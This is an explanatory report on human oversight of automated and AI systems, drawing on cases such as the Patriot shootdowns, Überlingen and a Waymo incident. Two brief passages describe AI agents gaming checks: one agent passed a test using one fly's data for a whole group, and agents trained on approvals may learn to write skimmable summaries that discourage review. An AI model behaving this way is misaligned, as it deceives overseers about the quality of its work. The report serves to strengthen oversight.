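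The groups then designed better interfaces on paper. All wanted to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on certain ones, such as those with zero or full marks, those just below the pass mark, or those where the AI was least certain. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it prompted people to judge every one. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them.

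The researchers derived four requirements from these discussions. Overseers want to understand their role, understand what the AI can do and how it decides, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with colleagues and with the AI. The researchers combined these requirements with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve points for designers to consider, some of which conflict. For example, some participants wanted the AI to appear as a colleague they could talk to, and one group added a dancing penguin. Such features might make the work more pleasant but could also lead people to rely on the AI too much.

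Leaving out the accept button works for exam marks because they can wait. Where a flight route takes effect only after the controller accepts it, leaving out the button would change the controller's job from approving routes to supervising them. The groups also never used their paper designs, so the workshops are evidence of what overseers want but didn't test whether the designs help them catch errors.

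In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) observed real oversight for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Each week, every tutor read at least five anonymised conversations and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors found the work repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

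In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter the conversations, share interesting ones with each other, save some for later and message students. Tutors also received comments on their own feedback. At the same time, the researchers revised the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had written so far.

The tutors valued the filter and the sharing page most. They had already been passing anonymised conversations to each other through private channels, so the page met an existing need. But they doubted that their comments made any difference. The assistant had changed only once, and they could not trace any change in its behaviour to their comments. They could observe the assistant but could hardly direct it. A better interface cannot fix this if the organisation does not use the overseers' corrections.

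The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. An interface can show such disagreements, but someone responsible for the course has to decide how the assistant should behave.

The tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, and the study had no comparison group. It recorded how they experienced the work but not how many of the assistant's errors they found. Some of their answers also conflicted. They praised the sharing page for creating a sense of community, but seven of the eight rated the task as sociable as before or less so.

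### Do AI agents weaken their overseers?

The tutors could choose when to read conversations, whereas many AI agents ask users for permission during a task. Mitchell and her colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society argue that current agent designs make people worse at overseeing the agents.

They first argue that the person who wants the agent to finish a job also has to check each step, and tends to approve without reading closely after many requests for permission. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts. One study found that experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Users who seldom intervene also lose track of the work and get out of practice, as overseers of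 older kinds of automation do.

Training an agent on people's approvals could make this worse, because a tired reviewer's approval counts as much as a careful reviewer's. The agent may then learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, making careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop, but their evidence covers its separate parts, not the whole cycle.

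They propose six groups of remedies:

- **Friction:** users record their own decision before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Decision design:** the agent asks for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and presents related changes together.
- **Monitoring:** the organisation checks whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or plants known errors.
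- **Training:** users practise the task without AI and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping.
- **Scheduling:** users take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- **Role design:** the organisation rewards careful review and chooses overseers who do not benefit from approving the output.

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Recording one's own decision first failed in the heart-sound trial, so it is a poor safeguard by itself, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several. Asking for fewer approvals has better support, because it applies the principle of alarm rationalisation to permission requests. Monitoring may reveal that a reviewer has stopped paying attention, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is workplace surveillance and that staff can adapt to whatever the organisation measures. If managers count the minutes spent on a review, people can leave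 the page open.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are needed, but point out that no interface can make up for exhausting sessions or for an overseer who lacks the necessary skills. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by noting that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent proposes actions for them to authorise. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. Much of the evidence in the paper comes from chatbots, essay writing and developers' own accounts, so it is uncertain how quickly or how much agents weaken their overseers.

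When a system presents changes together, some of them may already have taken effect by the time anyone looks, so this approach suits work that people can undo, such as edits to a draft. Before an agent deletes files or sends a payment, a person still has to check that action separately.

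## Authority to intervene and responsibility for the outcome

Some makers of automated systems argue that a person is in control because that person can veto the system's decisions, for example by refusing to approve an AI agent's payment. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission for consequential actions and users can stop it at any time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) quotes this as a typical promise of human oversight. Weapons makers offer similar assurances. Raytheon, for example, has described its Patriot air-defence system as having "automated operations" that a human can override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

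### What a veto has to include

The argument depends on what "can" means. A formal right to refuse gives a person control only if four further premises hold:

- The person has time to reach a judgement before the decision takes effect.
- The person has evidence other than the system's own output.
- The person may refuse without penalty.
- The refusal takes effect.

The Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged them from changing a job seeker's category formally had a veto but were not free to use it. Even when all four premises hold, a person may use the veto badly, as physicians did in the heart-sound trial when they abandoned correct answers.

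A veto also applies only to what the system proposes. An air traffic controller can reject a bad route, but a veto does not help with a conflict that the software never flagged.

Counting how often people use a veto can mislead a designer who wants to test it, because overseers of a very reliable system should seldom refuse. Checking each premise separately tells the designer more.

### Authority, capability and responsibility

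Authority is permission to intervene. Capability is the knowledge, skill, time and means to intervene effectively. Responsibility, in the sense that matters after an accident, is the duty to answer for the outcome. They can belong to three different people, although organisations often assume that one person has all three.

Suppose a hospital uses infusion pumps that set their own doses, and a faulty sensor makes one pump deliver too much medication. A technician at the manufacturer sees the fault on a remote monitor and could stop the pump with one command, but the contract forbids it and the technician is not responsible for patients. The hospital's equipment manager is allowed to shut down any pump, but does not know about the fault and is not responsible for patients either. The nurse signs the record of each dose and will be held responsible for an overdose, but the settings are locked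 and the display looks normal.

The technician has only the capability to stop the pump, the manager only the authority to stop it, and the nurse only responsibility for the outcome. The hospital could truthfully tell an inquiry that its staff had all three. For Sterz and colleagues, moral responsibility requires power over the outcome and knowledge of it. By that standard, the nurse is not to blame, despite having signed the record.

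### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains how the system and its operators share the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

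Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and misidentifying one is easier. Hawley's main criticism is that this mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a Patriot battery's crew saw the Tornado marked on their radar as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They queried the track with their identification equipment and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the pilots to be working.

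The crew had only about one minute, according to a copy of the British inquiry's summary on a pilots' forum, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*. The summary adds that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But it also describes how the Army had trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system. As far as this crew knew, waiting could also have killed them, which is a severe penalty for refusing even if no superior would have punished them.

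Their evidence was weak too. The symbol came from the system, and the missing reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that coalition forces' identification equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The board also found that a battery could be "very much alone". The battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak.

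After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to create a better veto. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. When a ballistic missile appeared on the display, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

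The ballistic missile was a false track produced by radar interference. When the Patriot missile switched on its seeker to look for its target, it found the F-18 instead. Standby had worked as a veto while it lasted, but the director either did not know or had forgotten that lifting it amounted to an order to fire.

### Why a reliable system still misled its crews

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the campaign. If the software mistook one coalition flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would classify 99.99% of those flights correctly. But it would also give about four false missile warnings alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, the two actual shootings of friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's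 engagements.

The crews were poorly prepared for this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing, according to which officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army shortened training and used less experienced crews after the 1991 Gulf War. Training rewarded rote drills, but following the drill during a false alarm leads to the wrong response. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

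Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in 1992, so he has an interest in showing that he was right. But the Defense Science Board independently reached a similar conclusion, that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

Automation also had benefits. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot.

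After the second shooting, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred their crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The crews could still detect a missile, but the authority to fire at it now lay with Air Force controllers, who would often have had too little time to decide. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested in an attack.

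### A robotaxi that took wrong advice

In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a machine failed to correct a person, the reverse of what happened in the Patriot cases. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has not yet determined the probable cause.

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied.

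Robotaxi companies argue that bad advice is harmless because the car can reject it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it questioned gave this assurance, but it considers the Austin incident a reason for doubt. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its car is designed to reject unsafe paths and that the company tests this before every software release.

But the agent in Austin answered a question of fact rather than suggesting a path. The car's software had sent the question because it needed more information. Software that can't tell whether a bus's signals are active has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about them, though a separate check might still make the car brake for a child in the road. The weak premise is probably the one about independent evidence, as it was for the Patriot crew.

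Nobody has publicly explained why the agent answered "No". The senator's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw old images because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely to be the main cause. Waymo accepts foreign licences only from its agents abroad, and this agent was in Michigan. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so a delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to have changed the right answer.

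Whatever the cause, a wrong "No" put children at risk, while a wrong "Yes" would only have made an empty car wait briefly. The software could require a second agent to confirm a "No", or keep the car stopped while its cameras continue to detect a stop arm. Asking a second agent would add work for a pool of agents that has already proved too small in an emergency, so it makes sense only for a few questions like this one.

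The software had problems with school buses before this incident. Waymo told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that after an update its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this and finished correcting the software on 17 November 2025, two months before the agent's wrong answer.

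Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an investigation of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The regulator has not yet established how many of the later incidents came from software and how many from remote advice, so the Austin case shows that a person can cause such an error, but not that people cause most of them.

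### AI-supported targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. During the war, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children.

The cause of that strike remains in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

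Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision. Amodei also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. A human may well make the final decision, as the crew that fired at the Tornado did, but that does not settle whether people controlled the choice of target.

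The pace of the strikes does not show whether reviewers had enough time either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, far too fast for a single reviewer, but 100 reviewers working in parallel could each spend almost two and a half hours per target. Planners may also have examined many targets before the war began. To judge the time available, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed each target, for how long, and what else they had to do.

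If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, more time might not have helped. A reviewer who checks a recommended target against the same old records will find that they agree. Recent images from another source would be a better check. If someone warned about the school and others ignored the warning, the failure was that a person with the relevant knowledge had no authority to stop the strike. These explanations point to different people, including those who maintained the records, received the warnings or set the pace. It would be premature to blame the last person who approved the target, or the software.

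### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest person, who had only limited control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, one of the researchers who studied Sepsis Watch, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

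The tactical director in the F-18 case comes close to this description. An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley argues that this was unwarranted because the board judged the evidence with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

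Others looked for causes beyond the operators' actions. The Defense Science Board pointed to faulty identification equipment, poor links between units, and Patriot's software and displays. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks earlier, to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. It argues that choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to the accidents, without denying that human error played a part.

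Blame does not always fall on the person closest to an accident. The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their rules. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented its findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The Vincennes investigators found no negligence either. The moral crumple zone is therefore best treated as a risk to look for, and it does not establish who deserves blame in a particular case. The Uber safety driver, for example, had a poorly designed job but still chose to watch television on a phone.

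Blaming one person can end the search for causes too soon. If the Army had replaced the tactical director and changed nothing else, the next director would have had the same launchers and could have given the same order.

Remote assistance agents are in a similar position. Waymo scores them on whether their answers are correct and how long they take. In its letter, the company promises "instant decertification for mistakes", with remedial training before agents return to live work. Taking an agent who has misread a stop arm off live work is reasonable, but Waymo also decides what agents see and how much speed counts toward their scores. It has not disclosed whether it decertified the agent in the Austin case.

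### Duties for builders and deployers

Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to AI agents in a report for Data & Society. They argue that intervention depends on knowing what the system can and can't do, being able to observe its work, and having some control over how it behaves. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. In their view, current designs emphasise intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

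In one example, a laboratory that tests agents on biological research tasks had an agent calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies under different lighting. The agent used one fly's data for the whole group, and by chance the result was close enough to pass the test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps.

Such reviews take time. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. A user who approves the answer without reading the log has the power to reject it but hardly any independent evidence for deciding whether to do so.

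Passi and Singh conclude that the duty to make oversight possible belongs to the builders of agents and the organisations that deploy them.

| Who | Duty | What it could involve |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Let users trace a result back to its causes | Clicking on part of a result shows the steps behind it |
| Builder | Let users set limits before the agent starts | Clear settings for file access, spending and required approvals |
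| Builder | Show what this user needs for this task | Detailed records for an expert, alerts and summaries for a beginner |
| Deployer | Secure the right to investigate | Access to logs and independent reviews as a condition of adopting the agent |
| Deployer | Give overseers authority and resources | Time, training, and a list of who may halt the agent or cancel its access |
| Deployer | Oversee at several levels | Controls for users, reviews by teams, audits by the organisation |

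The fieldwork supports the claim that checking an agent's work is difficult, even for experts who examine it afterwards without time pressure. It was done in a single laboratory, where a failed task harmed nobody, so it can't show who is blamed after a serious accident. It also doesn't test whether the proposed duties reduce harm. The Patriot cases offer some support from another field, because a better-trained crew would still have had the same unreliable identification equipment.

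### Why someone still has to be responsible

When duties are divided among builders, deployers and users, each can wait for the others to act, as the technician and the compliance officer did in the hiring case. After an accident, each can blame the others, and the people harmed may have nobody accountable to them. Someone also needs the authority to stop the system in an emergency without calling a meeting. In the experiments with teams of AI agents, the most reliable remedy included a single safety lead.

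Passi and Singh do not deny this, but they object to naming a responsible person and doing nothing more. An organisation can meet both demands by making one person responsible for the decision and another for the conditions under which people make it. In a Patriot battalion, the tactical director would answer for the order, and the commander who chose automatic mode would answer for whether the director knew which order would fire a missile.

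The organisation can then write the four premises into the operator's role: how long the operator has for each decision, which independent evidence is available, who protects an operator who refuses, and how the operator stops the system. If one of these is missing, the operator reports it, and a named manager either fixes the problem or accepts responsibility for continuing without it. Operators could blame a lack of time for every mistake, but logs of when each request arrived and what was on the screen would help an investigator check such a claim.

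The law can also place a duty on the organisation itself. Under the US recall system, Waymo had to explain the school-bus defect and how the company had corrected it. The regulator can now ask whether the correction worked without first finding an employee at fault. The duty covers software more clearly than the remote staff who advise it, since the senator's office points out that no federal standards govern remote assistance. The EU's AI Act is broader and gives both providers and deployers duties on human oversight.

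How an organisation responds to a mistake affects whether it hears about the next one. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), staff at the trucking company Aurora investigate what caused a remote assistant's error and may change the tools or procedures in response. Employees can report safety concerns and fatigue without fear of retaliation. Aurora has not published results showing how well this works. A company could combine this approach with Waymo's rule by taking an agent off live work after a serious mistake while its engineers examine the image and question the agent was given.

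## Handing over control and calling for help in time

An operator with full authority over an automated system can still act too late, especially when control or responsibility has to change hands first. When a machine hands over to a person, that person has to work out the situation from displays, often within seconds. At a shift change, both people know the time in advance, and the person leaving can answer questions. In an escalation, an operator passes a worsening problem to a supervisor or specialist, and usually has other work that can't wait.

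### Taking over from a machine

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation takes away the practice operators need for taking over. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has only watched an automatic controller for a long time may perform like a beginner. If the process starts to swing after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the fault or their own correction is the cause. Takeovers also require more skill than ordinary work, because they usually happen when something has gone wrong.

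Operators also need a picture of what the process is doing now. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who has to take over immediately can act only on minimal information. Calling the supervisor may not help, because the supervisor may be out of practice too.

The paper is short and does not measure how fast skills fade. The time people need to understand a situation also varies. The Paris controllers rarely needed more than a minute to survey a new position, but a colleague had been working there and had kept the flight strips up to date. The Patriot crews fit Bainbridge's argument better, since the Army found that some of their skills had declined after years of training for a different threat.

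Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control is too risky. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. A company that automates to save labour is unlikely to have budgeted for that training.

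### Automation that hides a growing problem

Taking over is even harder if the machine has been masking the problem. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, call the wider pattern decompensation, in which a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances build up.

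Suppose ice forming on one wing makes an aircraft tend to roll to the left. The autopilot corrects for this, using another 5% of its maximum correction each minute. The aircraft flies level for 20 minutes, until the autopilot reaches that maximum and the aircraft begins to roll. The pilot has seconds to respond, after watching 20 minutes of what looked like normal flight.

The pilot could not see the problem from the angle of the wings, because the autopilot was holding it steady. The amount of correction the autopilot was applying would have shown the trend within a few minutes. An alert at 50% would have given the pilot ten minutes to leave the icy air or take over gently. Showing how near a system is to its limits therefore also gives people more time to act.

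People can hide a growing problem in the same way. An operator who copes with one extra task after another may look fine to colleagues, and feel fine, until one more task is too much.

### A time budget for intervening

A designer can check whether an intervention is feasible by adding up its steps:

time needed = detect + understand + decide + act + wait for the effect

The time needed to notice a problem, respond and have the response take effect must be shorter than the time until harm occurs. Suppose two aircraft will come too close in 120 seconds. A controller takes 20 seconds to notice the alert, 25 to understand it, 10 to decide, and 15 to give an instruction and hear the pilot repeat it. The aircraft then needs 30 seconds to move far enough. The total is 100 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds.

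Now suppose the controller wants the supervisor to decide. The supervisor takes 15 seconds to arrive and another 25 to understand the problem. The table shows when each step is complete, in seconds after the alert appears. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Controller decides alone | Controller understands the problem, then calls | Controller calls on noticing the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller notices the alert | 20 | 20 | 20 |
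| Controller understands it | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Supervisor arrives | – | 60 | 35 |
| Supervisor understands it | – | 85 | 60 |
| One of them decides | 55 | 95 | 70 |
| Pilot has the instruction | 70 | 110 | 85 |
| Aircraft are safely apart | 100 | 140 | 115 |

If the controller works out what is wrong before calling, help comes 20 seconds too late. Calling immediately brings help with only five seconds to spare.

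The radio call and the aircraft's movement take 45 seconds whoever decides, so someone must start giving the instruction by second 75. Reaching the supervisor, explaining the problem and getting a decision takes 50 seconds, so the controller has to call by second 25, which is 20 seconds before the controller understands the problem. Under a rule such as "call when you are sure you need help", the controller would call too late. After second 25, the controller does better to act alone.

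Real times vary, so a time allowance based on averages will often be too short. The designer should base it on the slow cases, such as when the supervisor is at the far end of the room. An organisation can probably save the most time on the step in which the supervisor comes to understand the problem, because someone who has been following the work needs less explanation.

### How people hand over at a shift change

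Shift changes allow more time, and people in dangerous work have developed practices for using it. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) compared these practices in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They listed 21 practices from earlier research on mission control and comparisons with hospitals. Researchers who had observed the four settings for a total of 422 hours then searched their notes for each practice, and a second person who knew the setting checked their interpretation.

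The study found 19 of the 21 practices in at least one setting. In all four settings, people normally handed over face to face, and the person arriving could ask questions. They also checked the displays and looked through recent log entries. Both people put off other actions until the handover was finished, and the person leaving remained responsible until then. Colleagues could usually see when responsibility passed, because the new person took the seat or began answering the radio. One ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in one's headphones before the other person had handed over.

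Mission control had the most thorough handovers. Controllers wrote a one-paragraph summary beforehand and overlapped for an hour, so the person leaving could correct misunderstandings. They also explained their team's position on possible changes of plan, such as whether to switch off a leaking power unit during re-entry. In one exceptional case, a controller delayed the handover for several hours because a fault was still undiagnosed.

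A handover can also catch errors, because the new person sees the situation afresh. In 16 mission control handovers, incoming staff asked 75 questions, eight of them to check whether something was true, such as "Do you know that for sure?"

The study did not find two of the practices, repeating information back to confirm it and going through topics in the same order every time. They may still be useful. Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any practice prevents errors, and observers may have missed some practices because most of the notes came from studies with other aims. The study is a good source of ideas for designers but doesn't show which ones matter most.

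Poor handovers can contribute to serious accidents. Safety Solutions' *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* links the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform partly to a failure to tell incoming staff about missing equipment. It also summarises a review in which 12 of 14 papers on energy production named reading the logs as a top priority.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft over Überlingen, on the German shore of Lake Constance. All 71 people on board died. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for this airspace. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the events from flight recorders, radar data and interviews, including four with the controller handling the two aircraft.

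Two controllers were on night duty. When traffic was light, one usually went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance, a practice that management had tolerated for years. That evening, technicians changing the control centre's systems switched the radar to a reduced mode without the usual visual warning of conflicts, and later switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres.

The shift handover did not prepare the controllers for this. The departing supervisor mentioned technical work only in general terms, and neither controller had read the written notices. The controller who stayed knew that the reduced mode required more distance between aircraft, but did not know he had lost the visual warning.

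Then a delayed Airbus needed guidance to Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport. The controller had to handle it on a different radio frequency at a second workstation, and rolled his chair between the two. He tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen, but the backup telephone system had a fault. Meanwhile, the Tupolev and the Boeing were approaching each other at the same height.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS are at risk of colliding, their systems coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

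| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict warning appears in the neighbouring control centre at Karlsruhe |
| 116 | Karlsruhe starts calling Zurich, and fails to get through in eleven attempts |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both go down |
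| 32 | An audible conflict warning sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller saw the Tupolev begin to descend, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so it could not have shown him the Boeing's descent until the last 20 seconds.

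Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened, because the Boeing would have stayed level. Together, the two interventions led both aircraft to descend.

### Why the controller did not call anyone

The controller believed he could manage. He had adjusted to each new difficulty, and the BFU found it understandable that he saw no reason to call his colleague back. Once he knew about the conflict, there was no time to fetch anyone. If he had noticed it earlier, he could have solved it alone with one simple instruction. The visual warning would have given him about two and a half minutes.

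The controller had more help available than he knew. An extra system manager and a technical expert were in the control room to support the work, but nobody had explained their roles to him. One of the two assistants who had worked with him that evening knew of a mobile phone at the supervisor's desk but did not mention it. The assistants generally avoided commenting on how controllers worked because some controllers thought such comments overstepped the assistants' role.

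Karlsruhe could not help either. The manual required Zurich to tell neighbouring centres that the telephone lines were off, but it did not make anyone responsible for this, and nobody told them. The lines came back 55 seconds before the collision and calls began to reach Zurich, but nobody had told the controller that the telephone was working again, and he did not answer.

The BFU blames the late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the advice of TCAS, but it also faults the rules on TCAS and the management of the control centre. Its account of what the controller believed depends partly on his own statements, but the recordings independently establish the sequence of calls and instructions. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in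 Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

### Which instruction prevails

Before the collision, pilots had conflicting guidance on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. A 1997 training document, later recirculated by ICAO (2002), the UN's civil aviation agency, advised them to follow TCAS if the two disagreed. But ICAO's operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's judgement, and the Tupolev's manual ranked air traffic control above TCAS. FlightGlobal reported that Russian procedure put the controller first while European procedure put TCAS first.

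The same conflict had already led to a near miss over Japan in January 2001 that injured passengers and crew. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), the agency asked governments in August 2002 to take urgent action, and then strengthened its procedures. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless this would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction (ICAO, 2003). Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or nearby ground take priority over TCAS.

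This rule gives a machine's instructions priority over a person's. That seems right here because TCAS recalculates the conflict every second and coordinates with the other aircraft, while a controller has older data and may not know what TCAS has told the pilots. A tool that recommends routes several minutes ahead has neither advantage, so the rule does not justify obeying automation in general.

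EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic management organisation, described a later incident in which a controller and TCAS again gave opposite instructions. Both crews followed TCAS, and their aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart. The rule worked in this case, but one success does not prove that it always works.

The rule still depends on communication. Once pilots report a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must stop trying to change their flight path, but at Überlingen the report came 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction and the controller did not hear it. In 2003 ICAO planned to study sending such reports to controllers automatically. The rule also fails if one crew disobeys it. According to the BFU, a software change that existed in 2002 would have reversed the Boeing's instruction from "descend" to "climb", which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's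 crew had complied.

### What to settle before help is needed

A person under pressure has no time to work out whom to call or which instruction counts. An organisation can settle such things in advance:

| What to settle | What happened in Zurich | A rule that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| When to call | The controller thought he could cope and called nobody | A second controller returns if a second workstation opens or a warning system is off |
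| Whom to call, and how | His colleague was out of calling distance, and he did not know who else could help | Everyone on shift knows who is available, and someone tests the telephones before work starts |
| Who takes over the other work | He left the conflict to deal with the Airbus | The second controller takes the Airbus |
| What happens if nobody answers | Karlsruhe had to coordinate with Zurich before acting, but could not reach it | Each centre has an agreed next step and a deadline for taking it |

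The trigger for calling for help should usually be a visible change in working conditions. An operator who has missed a conflict can't call for help with it, but can still notice that the telephone is dead. Zurich's manual required undivided attention for an approach like that of the Airbus, and the BFU concluded that the situation needed at least two controllers. But nobody had written an instruction to fetch the second one. With a fixed trigger, the operator also doesn't have to decide whether to interrupt a colleague's rest, which the BFU thought a controller would likely be reluctant to do.

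When help arrives, the newcomer should generally take over the routine work, because the operator who called is already familiar with the problem and explaining it would take time. But if the operator needs a specialist's knowledge or a supervisor's authority, someone else may have to take over the routine work instead.

A fallback state is one judged safe enough for the system to enter if no human responds in time. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when stopping the process is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. People can do this if they have several minutes to work out what is happening, but a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She argues that nobody should build the system if engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

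The fallback state must also remain safe until a person arrives. Stopping in a junction may protect a robotaxi's passengers for a few seconds, but after several minutes the car may be blocking an ambulance. An air traffic control centre could stop accepting new aircraft into a sector while its controllers deal with those already there. Neighbouring centres would need to agree to this beforehand, since they would have to hold or redirect the traffic.

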